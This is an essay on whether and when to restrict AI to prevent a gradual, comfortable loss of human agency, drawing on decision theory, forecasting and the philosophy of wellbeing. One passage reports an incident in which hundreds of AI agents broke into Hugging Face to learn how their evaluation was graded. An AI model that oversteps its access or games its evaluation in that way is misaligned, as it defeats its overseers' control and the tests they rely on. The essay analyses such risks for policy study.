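Suppose convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a ratio that goes back to the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone. Then P must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as lawyers usually assume in disputes about money, P only has to exceed 50%. These two thresholds explain why the verdicts differed in the cashier's case.

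Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), objected that criminal courts don't work this way. On Kaplan's formula, a jury might convict a man of burglary on slight evidence if he was unemployed and had a bad record, because a wrongful conviction would do him little harm and might deter the real burglar. The law forbids such reasoning because a criminal court has to decide what the accused did. A legislature deciding whether to restrict a technology is weighing future outcomes and accuses nobody, so the method suits it better.

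Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, extended the idea to hazardous chemicals. In his example, ten million women take an anti-nausea drug that may cause birth defects. Each gets relief worth $30 more than the drug costs to supply, for a total benefit of $300 million. If the drug does cause birth defects, the harm is $1 billion. A court that wants to minimise costs should hold the maker liable, and so discourage similar drugs, once the probability of harm exceeds 0.3 ($300 million divided by $1 billion). Requiring a 50% probability would be too strict, because leaving a harmful drug on sale has a net cost of $700 million, while losing a harmless one costs $300 million.

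This low threshold produces many false alarms. Page imagines 1,000 cases with the same stakes but different evidence. The court would find the maker liable in 700 of them. About 340 of those 700 drugs would be harmless, while about 30 harmful drugs would stay on sale. Anyone who adopts a similar standard for AI has to accept that many of the restrictions it justifies will turn out to have been unnecessary.

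### A rule for restricting AI

AI differs from Page's drug in two ways. Withdrawing the drug removes its harm entirely, whereas a restriction on AI might only make a loss of agency somewhat less likely. And everyone agrees that birth defects are bad, but people disagree about the test case. A rule for restricting AI has to allow for both differences:

restrict if q × p × e × L > C

- q is the credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, that the future is as bad as the advocate claims.
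- p is the probability of that future without the restriction.
- e is the share of that probability which the restriction removes, and it depends on how far present choices affect the outcome.
- L is the loss if the future arrives and is as bad as she claims. A loss that nobody can reverse will usually have a larger L.
- C is the cost of the restriction, including any cures it delays.

Without the restriction, the expected loss is q × p × L. The restriction lowers the probability from p to p × (1 − e) but imposes a loss of C on society. It is worthwhile if the expected loss it removes, q × p × e × L, is greater than C.

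Let C be 1, so that L measures how many times worse the loss is than the restriction, and let q be 0.5:

| Loss (L) | Share of the probability removed (e) | Condition | Probability needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5p > 1 | Above 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5p > 1 | No probability is enough |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50p > 1 | Above 0.02 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They show that a restriction may not be justified even if the future it targets is dreadful and certain. With L at 100 and e at 0.01, the restriction saves at most 0.5 and costs 1. An advocate who argues only that the future is bad and likely, without addressing whether her law would change it, may be supporting a law that costs more than it saves.

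The standard also depends heavily on the measure. Suppose a disclosure duty has the same small effect (e = 0.01) but costs a hundredth as much. If L is still 100, the duty is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.02, whereas no probability could justify the more expensive measure. This is a second reason to give advocates of disclosure a light burden of proof.

When L is 10,000, a future with a 3% probability justifies a restriction, so the advocate doesn't have to show that the future is more likely than not. But she should acknowledge that her law is very unlikely to avert a real catastrophe. With p just above 0.02, the chance that it does is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Otherwise, society bears the burden of the law and gets no benefit from it.

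A restriction can also backfire, which makes e negative. If a licensing law left one company in charge of all the powerful systems, it might speed up the loss of agency it was meant to prevent. A larger L would then strengthen the case against the law. If people think the law is equally likely to remove 2% of the probability or add 2%, its average effect is zero, and no loss, however large, could justify the law.

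### When waiting is worth its cost

The rule assumes that a government decides only once. Often it could wait, and waiting can be valuable if one of the options is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this idea for land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. If people leave a wilderness alone this year, they can still build on it next year, but they can't restore it once they have built. Economists call the advantage of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if people are uncertain, the step is irreversible, and they have a chance to learn more.

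Suppose a country is considering an irrevocable handover of some public authority to AI. In 90% of cases the handover brings a gain of 10, and in 10% it brings a loss of 60. Going ahead now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

so a government that had to decide today would go ahead. Waiting costs 2 in delayed benefits. If the wait reveals which case holds, the government proceeds only in the good one, and waiting is worth

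0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

If the government learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble as before but has lost 2 to the delay, so waiting is worth 1.

The government won't know beforehand whether it will learn anything by waiting. Waiting is worth 7 if it produces a clear answer and 1 if it doesn't. If the chance of a clear answer is s, the expected value of waiting is 7s + 1 × (1 − s), or 1 + 6s, which is better than going ahead only when s is above one third. A pause during which nobody studies the question is therefore hard to defend.

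Irreversibility matters just as much. Suppose the government could cancel the handover as soon as it went wrong, reducing the loss in the bad case from 60 to 5. Going ahead would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5, which is better than waiting, even if waiting were sure to give an answer. So in the recoverable version of the test case, it may be wiser to try delegation and watch what happens, provided that people would notice the trouble and act on it.

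The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive in time to change course before risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone can speed up its collection. In the test case, researchers could learn within a few years whether officials who rely on AI drafts can still write a law themselves, and whether a ministry that tried to take a task back succeeded. This might require letting some ministries delegate, so the most informative pause would stop irrevocable steps but allow small trials. Other questions would take much longer to answer, since the served and drifting versions might look alike for a generation. Waiting can improve the estimates of p and e much more than the estimate of q, which depends on values rather than observation.

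Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die during a pause. Those deaths should be included in the 2 assigned to the harm from waiting. If they raise that figure above 6, going ahead is better even when waiting would reveal everything.

### Comparing losses across moral theories

Putting a number on q hides a problem about moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is valuable rather than about what will happen. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the welfare view, on which only health and happiness matter, and the agency view, on which self-government matters as well and losing it is a disaster. The rule multiplies the agency view's loss by 0.5 and treats the test case as neutral if the welfare view is correct.

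That is too generous to the advocate, because on the welfare view the test case may be a better future than any other available. Let G be the gain on that view, excluding the delayed benefits already included in C. The quantity to weigh becomes q × L − (1 − q) × G. If L is 100 and G is 20, this is 40 instead of 50, and with e at 0.1 the probability must exceed 0.25 instead of 0.2. If G is also 100, the gain and loss cancel, and no probability justifies a restriction.

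It is harder to explain why 100 on one view can be compared with 20 on the other. A theory of value can rank outcomes and give the relative sizes of the differences between them, but its numbers have no natural unit. If we multiply every number in the agency view by ten, anyone who holds that view will still make the same choices. But L rises from 100 to 1,000, and the probability required by the original rule falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Whether to restrict would then depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

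A promising way to compare the two views is to find something both count as bad, such as a year of serious illness, and ask a defender of the agency view how many such years people should accept to keep governing themselves. Her answer need not be zero, since people have risked their lives for independence and for the vote, although many of them also hoped for better treatment. This method assumes that a year of illness is equally bad on both views, which is plausible but can't be proved. Even a rough comparison seems better than acting on whichever view seems more probable and ignoring the other, because someone whose credence in the agency view slipped from 0.51 to 0.49 would then have to reverse her whole policy.

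A milder version of the same problem arises in criminal law. According to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, evidence scholars have tried for more than half a century to ground the criminal standard in decision theory, and they still disagree about how desirable the four possible outcomes of a trial are. If they can't agree on how bad a wrongful acquittal is, people are unlikely to agree on how bad a gradual, painless loss of human agency would be.

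The rule is still useful for working out what a person's position on a restriction implies about q × L. If a restriction costs 1 and removes 1% of a 5% probability, someone who would impose it must believe that q × L is at least 2,000, and an opponent who accepts those figures must believe that it is no more than 2,000. Each can then say whether she believes that, and both will at least know that they are arguing about the size of q × L.

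The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that how good or bad an outcome is may depend on a person's moral values, and they want governments to prefer policies that people with a wide range of values can accept. Like Gaus's principle, this approach favours a disclosure duty over a ban, but it gives less guidance when every option conflicts with someone's values, as both a ban and an irrevocable handover would.

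### Huge losses and tiny probabilities

An advocate can make the required probability as small as she likes by raising L. If q is 0.5 and e is 0.01, an L of a trillion would justify a restriction at any probability above one in five billion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) warn about this kind of reasoning in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Some people, they write, treat extinction as an unfathomable loss because it would prevent every future life. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a minute chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. By that logic, preventing extinction would always be everyone's top priority.

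Acting on a small probability can be reasonable. A driver is right to fasten her seat belt for a short trip, although the chance of a serious crash is far below one in 10,000, because researchers have counted crashes and measured what belts do. Nobody has comparable evidence that a particular AI law has a one in five billion chance of saving civilisation. The same law might, with an equally small probability, help a government make itself impossible to remove, or delay the system that would have stopped a plague. When people can't tell which of these remote possibilities is more likely, they don't know whether e is positive or negative, and a larger L increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit.

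Ignoring every probability below some cut-off, say one in a million, has a serious defect as a rule for gradual disempowerment, because a government could ignore a larger risk by dividing it into small enough parts. Suppose a thousand separate handovers each carry a one-in-two-million chance of a permanent loss of control. Together they carry a chance of about one in 2,000, but a government that examined them one at a time would ignore them all.

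Capping L avoids that defect. A cap is also easier to defend for the test case than for extinction, since the people in the test case are alive and well. But somebody has to choose the cap, and the difference between 100 and 10,000 can determine whether a restriction is justified.

The better remedy is to demand evidence for p and e before L enters the calculation. The advocate would have to describe how the loss would come about and how the restriction would make it less likely, and support both with some observations. The court in the Pfizer case imposed a similar requirement when it refused to let ministers act on mere conjecture. Requiring such evidence would exclude the chance of one in five billion but allow a well-supported 2%.

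### Are forecasts of AI catastrophe good enough?

Politicians and officials already cite estimates of the risk from AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, as other politicians and experts called for curbs. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because her own estimate was only 15%.

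Narayanan and Kapoor use Khan's remark to show that such figures convey little. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. She can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate from a reliable model, as a poker player can, but no such model exists for technology and politics. Otherwise she has to rely on judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate among AI experts was a 3% chance of extinction by AI by 2100, and a quarter of them said 12% or more. Among forecasters with a proven record, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter said close to zero. Months of discussion and cash incentives for persuading others changed few minds.

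A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that she can estimate the probability of very rare events, because ordinary forecasts hardly test that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, yet it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be confident, using a standard scoring method, that the first was better. Under the same method, the penalty for saying zero is unlimited if the event happens, so a cautious forecaster will lean towards the high end of her range.

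They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of such figures. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. Some legal theorists take a related view of trials, that a probability can be high enough and still be the wrong kind of evidence for coercing someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Any given spectator probably didn't pay, but most people think it would be wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against one on that basis alone.

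Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagrees, arguing in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that assigning probabilities to unique and distant events is useful and can help policymakers. A reader who commented on the original essay raised a more damaging objection. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI is likely to increase the risk, and it is hard to see how they know that if nobody can estimate such risks. In terms of the rule, they are confident about the sign of e while denying that anyone can estimate p.

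A government that declines to act also relies on an estimate. When L is 10,000 and e is 0.01, a government that refuses the restriction is betting that p is below 2%. Imprecise forecasts can still be useful. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasts of a comfortable loss of agency had the same spread as the tournament's forecasts of extinction. If a restriction required a probability above 20%, at least three quarters of the AI experts and at least three quarters of the skilled forecasters would give a probability too low to justify it, so a government could reject the restriction without deciding which group to trust. If it required only 2%, the typical AI expert's forecast would justify the restriction and the typical skilled forecaster's would not, so the unreliability of the forecasts would affect the decision.

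Page's work on chemicals suggests that in such a case a court should average the probabilities it considers plausible, weighted by its confidence in each, and compare the result with the threshold. He shows that when the evidence is weak and the possible harm is severe, it is too lax to ask only whether the probability of harm is more likely than not to exceed the threshold. Suppose a minister is 80% confident that the true probability is 0.1% and 20% confident that it is 12%. She thinks it unlikely that the probability exceeds the 2% threshold, but her average is about 2.5%, which is enough to justify a restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that her 80% is also a guess, so averaging uses her uncertainty consistently but doesn't improve her evidence.

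Their later work leaves more room for restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* they still reject cost-benefit calculations based on such probabilities, and add that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. They recommend measures that would help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions proved false, such as transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but say that it needs a stronger justification. They want a still stronger one if a measure burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Much of this fits the rule, since a burden on innocent companies adds to C. However, they doubt that anyone can quantify the harm of breaching liberal principles.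 The rule does not resolve this objection and only requires people to state their estimate openly.

Forecasters can now also count actual loss-of-control incidents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) responds to one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Such incidents provide little evidence about the test case, in which people willingly hand over their decisions and no AI has to break into anything.

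People might disagree about whether a comfortable loss of agency had happened, which makes it harder to forecast than extinction in one respect. But a gradual process would pass many milestones on the way, which makes it easier in another. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters can do useful work on milestones such as changes in the labour market, where a track record is informative. For example, a forecaster could predict that officials who reject 20% of the laws AI systems draft for them one year will reject only 2% five years later. That fall alone wouldn't prove a loss of control, since the drafts might have improved, but researchers could test whether the officials were still able to spot a bad draft.

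## Can people be worse off if nobody suffers?

Whether contented people have lost anything depends on what wellbeing is, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it. Counting how often officials reject an AI draft cannot settle that question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three groups. The groups differ most sharply over the served version of the test case, in which AI systems reliably give people what they want and nobody can realistically take back control.

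### Three theories of wellbeing

Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. By that measure, people in the served version are better off than people today, because they are healthier and happier. Losing control could harm them only by making them less happy, and it doesn't. A hedonist can still fear the drifting version, but because of the decline of the hospitals rather than the loss of control itself.

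On desire theories, a person's life goes better the more she gets what she wants, and merely believing that she has it isn't enough. In the test case, a voter named Ruth wants good laws and doesn't mind who writes them, so she has lost nothing. Another voter, Tom, wants the voters to decide, and thinks they do, because he has never heard of the options that AI left off the ballot. He isn't getting what he wants, although he feels fine and will never find out.

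Desire theories therefore allow for a loss without suffering, but only for people like Tom. If AI-run schools made everyone like Ruth, there would be no loss according to these theories. Some desire theorists try to prevent this by counting only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. That works only if Ruth would want a say once she understood her position, and she might not.

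According to objective-list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The lists often include friendship, knowledge and achievement, and many include autonomy. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed ten capabilities that every government owes its citizens, though she did not offer them as a full theory of wellbeing. One is the ability to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. People in the served version lack this ability, however content they are. People in the recoverable version may still have it, because Nussbaum is concerned with what people are able to do, whether or not they do it.

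A critic can reply that most people hardly have this capability now. One voter among forty million almost never changes a result, and a shop assistant has no say in which drugs get developed. A defender could answer that belonging to a self-governing people is a good its members share, much as a violinist shares in a symphony that would sound the same without her. That is plausible, but it goes beyond the claim that autonomy is good for people, since someone can run her own life without having any part in running her country.

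### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after others. If only experiences mattered, people should plug in for life. Nozick thought they would refuse, and concluded that something else must matter to them.

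Nozick suggested that people want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. Most of this does not count against the test case, where people have real friends and climb real mountains. But Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result that a person would have produced herself. He found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us", and thought people might want to live their lives themselves. The AI systems in the test case are rather like a result machine for a whole society.

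In 1989, Nozick added that people want to choose freely, not only to seem to. He also held that a connection to reality matters whether or not anyone desires it, which moved him from a desire theory towards an objective list theory.

The step from what people prefer to what is good for them needs defending. Most people value wealth, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, but those who don't aren't necessarily making a mistake. A better argument is that when many people care about something for its own sake, the best explanation is that it is valuable. That argument fails if a bias explains their preference equally well.

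### What the surveys found

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question. He asked 72 American students to imagine that they were already in a machine, and whether they would want to leave. He told a third of them that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum security jail, another third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and the rest nothing about their real lives.

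Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year students in New Zealand one of seven stories. One was Nozick's own. In another, a stranger named Boris had spent half his life in a machine, where he had enjoyed himself much more than in reality, and the students chose whether he would spend the rest of his life in the machine or in reality. Weijers had them choose for someone who was used to both in order to weaken status quo bias.

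Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared an experience machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story of a character named Boris so that he would be equally happy either way. In the 2018 talk *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers reported what happened when the chooser's friends and family had already entered machines of their own.

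| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or be a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or return to an undescribed life | 46% |
| Weijers | Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers | The machine for Boris, who was happier in it | 55% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A machine | 29% |
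| Hindriks and Douven | A pill | 53% |
| Rowland | The machine for Boris, equally happy either way | Under 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | A machine for oneself | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with friends and family already in machines | 68% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites De Brigard's prison result as evidence of status quo bias, but people would refuse prison without any such bias. His group who heard nothing about their real lives makes a fairer comparison. Suppose that a share r of people would choose reality if they were used to neither option, and that status quo bias moves a further share b towards staying where they are. Weijers's students, who started in reality, give r + b = 84%, and De Brigard's group, who started in the machine, give r − b = 54%. On these figures, r is 69% and b is 15%, so most people would choose reality even without the bias.

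This is a rough estimate. De Brigard had 24 students in each group, so his 54% could easily be wrong by 20 points, which would change r by 10 points. His students may also have chosen to stay because leaving meant losing everyone they knew.

Weijers's own experiments point to a similar effect from status quo bias. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher with the story about Boris than with Nozick's. Weijers attributes 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing distractions such as the fear that the machine might break down. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story.

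*The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) reports evidence against the idea that philosophers' training protects them from such biases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality in that research misread or embellished the story, compared with 39% of other people.

Rowland's result is the strongest evidence against hedonism. When happiness was equal, 73 of his 81 participants chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. More might have said so if given the option, though probably not most of them.

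Many people apparently value reality but will trade it for enough pleasure. Stevenson (2018) argues in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that surveys of this kind reveal such trade-offs rather than what is valuable in itself. The test case offers better health and more wealth, so someone who agreed with Rowland's majority could still accept it.

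The surveys are also weaker evidence about agency than about other things the machine takes away. In Weijers's later study, a majority refused the machine when it would part them from friends and family, and a majority accepted it when those people were already gone. Nobody in the test case has to give up friends or family. Half of Hindriks and Douven's participants would take a pill that changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world. The test case is closer to the pill than to the machine in that people stay in the real world.

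The closest thing to a test of agency alone is an accidental difference in wording between two runs of the Boris experiment. In the earlier run, Weijers told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris. In the later run, students read that people in the machine only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and 55% chose it. Groups of this size could easily differ by that much by chance. The students may have barely noticed the change, but the drop would probably have been bigger if they cared greatly about whether decisions were real.

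### A machine that people programme themselves

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover described a closer match to the test case in *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984). He began with a kind government that makes people happier by altering their desires, then changed the example to remove each objection in turn. People might resent being in the power of others, so he replaced the government with a machine that the community programmes by unanimous agreement. It knows each person better than she knows herself. If a would-be painter has more talent for engineering, it makes him want to be an engineer. It has safeguards against faults, and if people dislike uniformity, they can programme it to encourage variety.

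Glover thought two objections would remain. A benevolent machine would probably avoid risk by suppressing disruptive new ideas, so human life might stop developing. People would also no longer shape themselves. Their outlook changes over the years anyway, but it matters to them that the change comes from their own decisions and responses to events.

The systems in the test case do not rewrite anyone's desires directly, which weakens the second objection. But they decide what schools teach, and a system that chose the curriculum for fifty years would greatly influence what people wanted. Glover accepted that parents and teachers always influence children, so his objection applies only if AI leaves people less able to revise what they have learned than other teachers do.

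Glover raised a related worry about a "dreamworld", a shared experience machine in which people really communicate and their decisions affect one another. He was troubled that scientists inside it could discover nothing about the outside world that its programmers had not put in. He compared moving there for good to sticking one's head in a bag for ever. The test case is less enclosed, because the science is real and people can read about it, even if AI systems make the discoveries. But Glover also noted that a scientist who fails to solve a problem may not be quite consoled to hear that someone else has.

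Another of Glover's examples suggests that a lack of agency may not be the problem. In the Human Zoo, thousands of people spend their lives on projects they chose, such as building marzipan towers or knitting huge maps of the moon. They are autonomous, contented and all different, yet Glover doubted the quality of their lives. A reader who dislikes the test case may be imagining lives like these. If so, wider interests might solve the problem without giving anyone more control.

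Glover knew that such examples have limits. In a footnote he quotes the philosopher Nancy Davis, who warned that people's reactions to science fiction may not carry over to ordinary cases.

### When contentment is weak evidence

The people in the test case would probably say they were happy with their lives. A critic who thinks they have lost something has to explain why their saying so doesn't settle the matter.

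An adaptive preference is one that people form, without noticing, because their options are limited. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster explained the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Nussbaum describes women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had not complained, because they didn't know that life could be different. After they learned more from a government programme, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from health workers.

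Those women were visibly unwell, whatever they said. The people in the test case are healthy and lack only agency, whose value is in dispute. A critic would be arguing in a circle to call their contentment adaptive because they lack agency, and then to call that lack bad because their contentment is adaptive.

People today may also have adapted to their circumstances. They have never had a ruler they could safely trust, so perhaps they value self-government because they have had no alternative. If adaptation discredits the contentment of people in the test case, it may also discredit people's present attachment to voting and work.

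Still, people's contentment can't prove that they are no worse off. Glover considered a planner who answers every objection to his utopia by designing people who don't mind. He pointed out that this reply would work against any objection to anything. It would make slavery acceptable, so long as the planner designed people who liked being slaves.

Elster suggested looking for evidence in people's options. If people are free to do something and equally free not to, necessity can't explain why they want to do it. Contentment in the recoverable version could therefore be good evidence, because people there could take control back and have not. It would be weaker evidence in the served version, where people have no choice.

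Glover proposed a "symmetry test": one way of life is probably better than another if people who have tried both prefer it, whichever they are living in now. To compare Austria with Switzerland, for example, one would ask people who had emigrated in each direction. Asking both groups guards against nostalgia and people's tendency to make the best of where they are. For AI, researchers could compare towns that hand most of their decisions to AI with towns that don't, and question people who had moved each way. If both groups preferred the self-governing towns, the critic would have real support. If both preferred the other towns, she would need to explain why. Researchers would still need to interpret the results carefully, because AI that chose what people read might also influence their answers.

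Once every country had made the same change, nobody could run this test. Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery rests partly on a similar point. Mill respected people's choices because they were evidence that what people chose was desirable, or at least bearable, to them, but someone who has sold himself cannot later make a choice that would show the sale was a mistake. This explains why a slave's contentment is poor evidence that he is no worse off, though it doesn't prove that he is worse off.

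### The slave of a kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has an objection to the test case that does not depend on anyone's wellbeing. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considered a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes, but he is unfree because the master could interfere whenever he pleased. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, where one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to respect the other's interests or opinions. A law can restrict people without dominating them, provided that they control the government that makes it.

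The people in the test case seem to fit this description because AI systems shape their laws and their votes do not control those systems. However, Pettit held that only an agent, such as a person, a company or a group, can dominate, and not a mere system or network.

Whether AI counts as an agent depends on the definition. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit use an undemanding one, in which an agent is anything that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on those representations to pursue its goals. Their example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. A single AI that ran a country in pursuit of stable goals would easily meet this definition, and could dominate people without having feelings or a humanlike will.

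Thousands of separate programs with no common goal probably would not count as one agent. Living under them would be more like living in a harsh climate, which limits what people can do but does not dominate them. The people behind the programs might still dominate others. If a company's engineers could change what the programs do, they would have the master's power over everyone else, even if they never used it.

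If nobody could change the programs, the engineers would lose that power too, and the domination might end just as humans lost the last of their control. Under Pettit's theory, a handover that leaves a few people in charge or installs a single AI ruler is more clearly objectionable than a slide into a system that nobody runs.

Pettit's reasons for caring about domination also apply unevenly here. A slave lives with uncertainty, has to flatter his master, and is seen by everyone as his master's inferior. If people knew that the systems would always serve them, they would have no uncertainty and no need to flatter. They might still feel inferior, or they might see the systems as infrastructure and not compare their rank with it.

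Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of people could always overpower anyone else. If an unused power is enough to make others unfree, nobody has ever been free. A defender of Pettit therefore has to explain which unused powers make people unfree, and why a reliable AI's are among them.

### For whom is it bad?

Suppose that agency is good for people after all. It can still be hard to say who has lost it, because of what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

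1. Who comes into existence depends on exactly when couples conceive. A month later, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child.
2. Handing most decisions to AI would change where people live and work and whom they meet, and so which children they have.
3. After several generations, hardly anyone in the AI-run country would have existed if it had kept human control.
4. Their lives are well worth living, so the handover did not make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
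5. If an outcome can be bad only by being worse for somebody, their lack of control does not make the handover bad.

Parfit illustrated the second step by asking how many of his readers could truly say they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

The argument does not cover people who are already alive when humans lose control. If that loss took thirty years, most of the people who lost their influence could complain that they once had it. The argument also does not cover later choices. In the recoverable version, an official who could return control to people already born but refuses may make them worse off. But the argument does apply to a law meant to protect people living two centuries from now.

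The non-identity problem also removes an argument for the handover, which is that AI would benefit future generations by sparing them from cancer. The handover would change who is born, so the people who would have had cancer under human government are mostly not the people who would be healthy under AI. If this means that the handover does not make later generations worse off, it also means that the handover does not make them better off.

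Parfit's own response was to judge futures by quality of life, without requiring that anyone be made worse off. He proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two futures, the one with the lower quality of life is worse, even if different people live in it. This seems right about health. If a policy leads to sickly people being born when another would have led to different, healthy people, the outcome is worse, although none of the sickly people are worse off because of the policy. To use this principle against the test case, however, the critic has to show that a life without agency is worse, and the theories of wellbeing disagree about that.

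In 1982, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case that supports a different response. A rich man offers a couple $50,000 to have a child who will be his slave. They had not planned to have children, but they accept because they want a yacht. The child's life is worth living, and without the deal she would not have existed. Most people think the couple wrong her anyway. If so, one generation could wrong the next by bringing it into a condition that nobody should be in, without making anyone worse off. The case applies to AI only if living under systems that serve people well is such a condition, and someone who compares those systems to plumbing will deny that it is.

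Others hold that a future can be worse without being worse for anyone or containing worse lives. Kulveit and colleagues' phrase about a loss of human potential suggests such a view, since what humanity might have achieved does not belong to any one person. The English philosopher G. E. Moore held an extreme version of this view. He thought it better that a beautiful world exist than a heap of filth, even if no one would ever see either. Glover disagreed. He wrote that if he found Moore painting the walls of a dark railway tunnel because painted walls are better even when unseen, he could not prove him irrational, but would take up a second paint spray only out of politeness. Glover still valued the open-ended growth of human understanding, because it enriches conscious lives. That makes his view easier to accept than Moore's, but it also means that discoveries by AI would count in favour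 of the test case if people understood and enjoyed them.

### What the intrinsic case has to assume

To condemn the served version without predicting any suffering, a critic needs several premises, and reasonable people reject each of them:

- **More than feelings matter.** Hedonists deny this. Rowland's survey suggests that they are a small minority, although De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that bias and aversion to risk may explain why people refuse the machine.
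- **Agency is good for people who don't want it.** Desire theorists deny this, unless those people would want it if they knew more.
- **The agency that matters includes a share in running society.** Someone who thinks that autonomy means running one's own life can deny this, since people in the test case still do much of that.
- **A future can be bad without leaving its inhabitants worse off than they would have been.** Those who think that every bad outcome must be worse for somebody deny this. The critic can do without it if she is concerned only with people who are alive during the handover.

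A critic who relies on Pettit can drop the second premise, because domination does not depend on what the slave wants. But she then has to show that the systems are agents or that somebody controls them.

The evidence supports the first premise well but the third hardly at all. The surveys tested contact with reality, friendship and pleasure, and none included a question about giving up a say in one's country's laws while keeping everything else. The intrinsic case therefore shows that people can be worse off without suffering, as Tom is when he mistakenly believes that his vote counts. It doesn't show that Ruth is worse off, and a comfortable loss of agency might eventually produce a nation of people like her.

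## When is a loss of control a catastrophe rather than a cost?

Even if contented people lose something when AI systems take over their decisions, the loss may be worth bearing. A patient who moves into a good nursing home gives up control of her meals and timetable, and her family would call that a cost rather than a catastrophe. Writers on existential risk have defined catastrophe in several ways, and which of the three versions of the test case count as catastrophes depends on the definition. People could still take back control in the recoverable version, but not in the other two. The drifting version is the only one in which the systems slowly stop serving them.

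### How much has to be lost

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of an existential catastrophe in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. One type is flawed realisation, in which humanity develops nearly all the technology it ever could, but in a way that is dismally flawed and cannot be fixed. People may use the technology so poorly that they achieve only a small fraction of the value within reach, or they may use it well at first but in a state that is bound to deteriorate.

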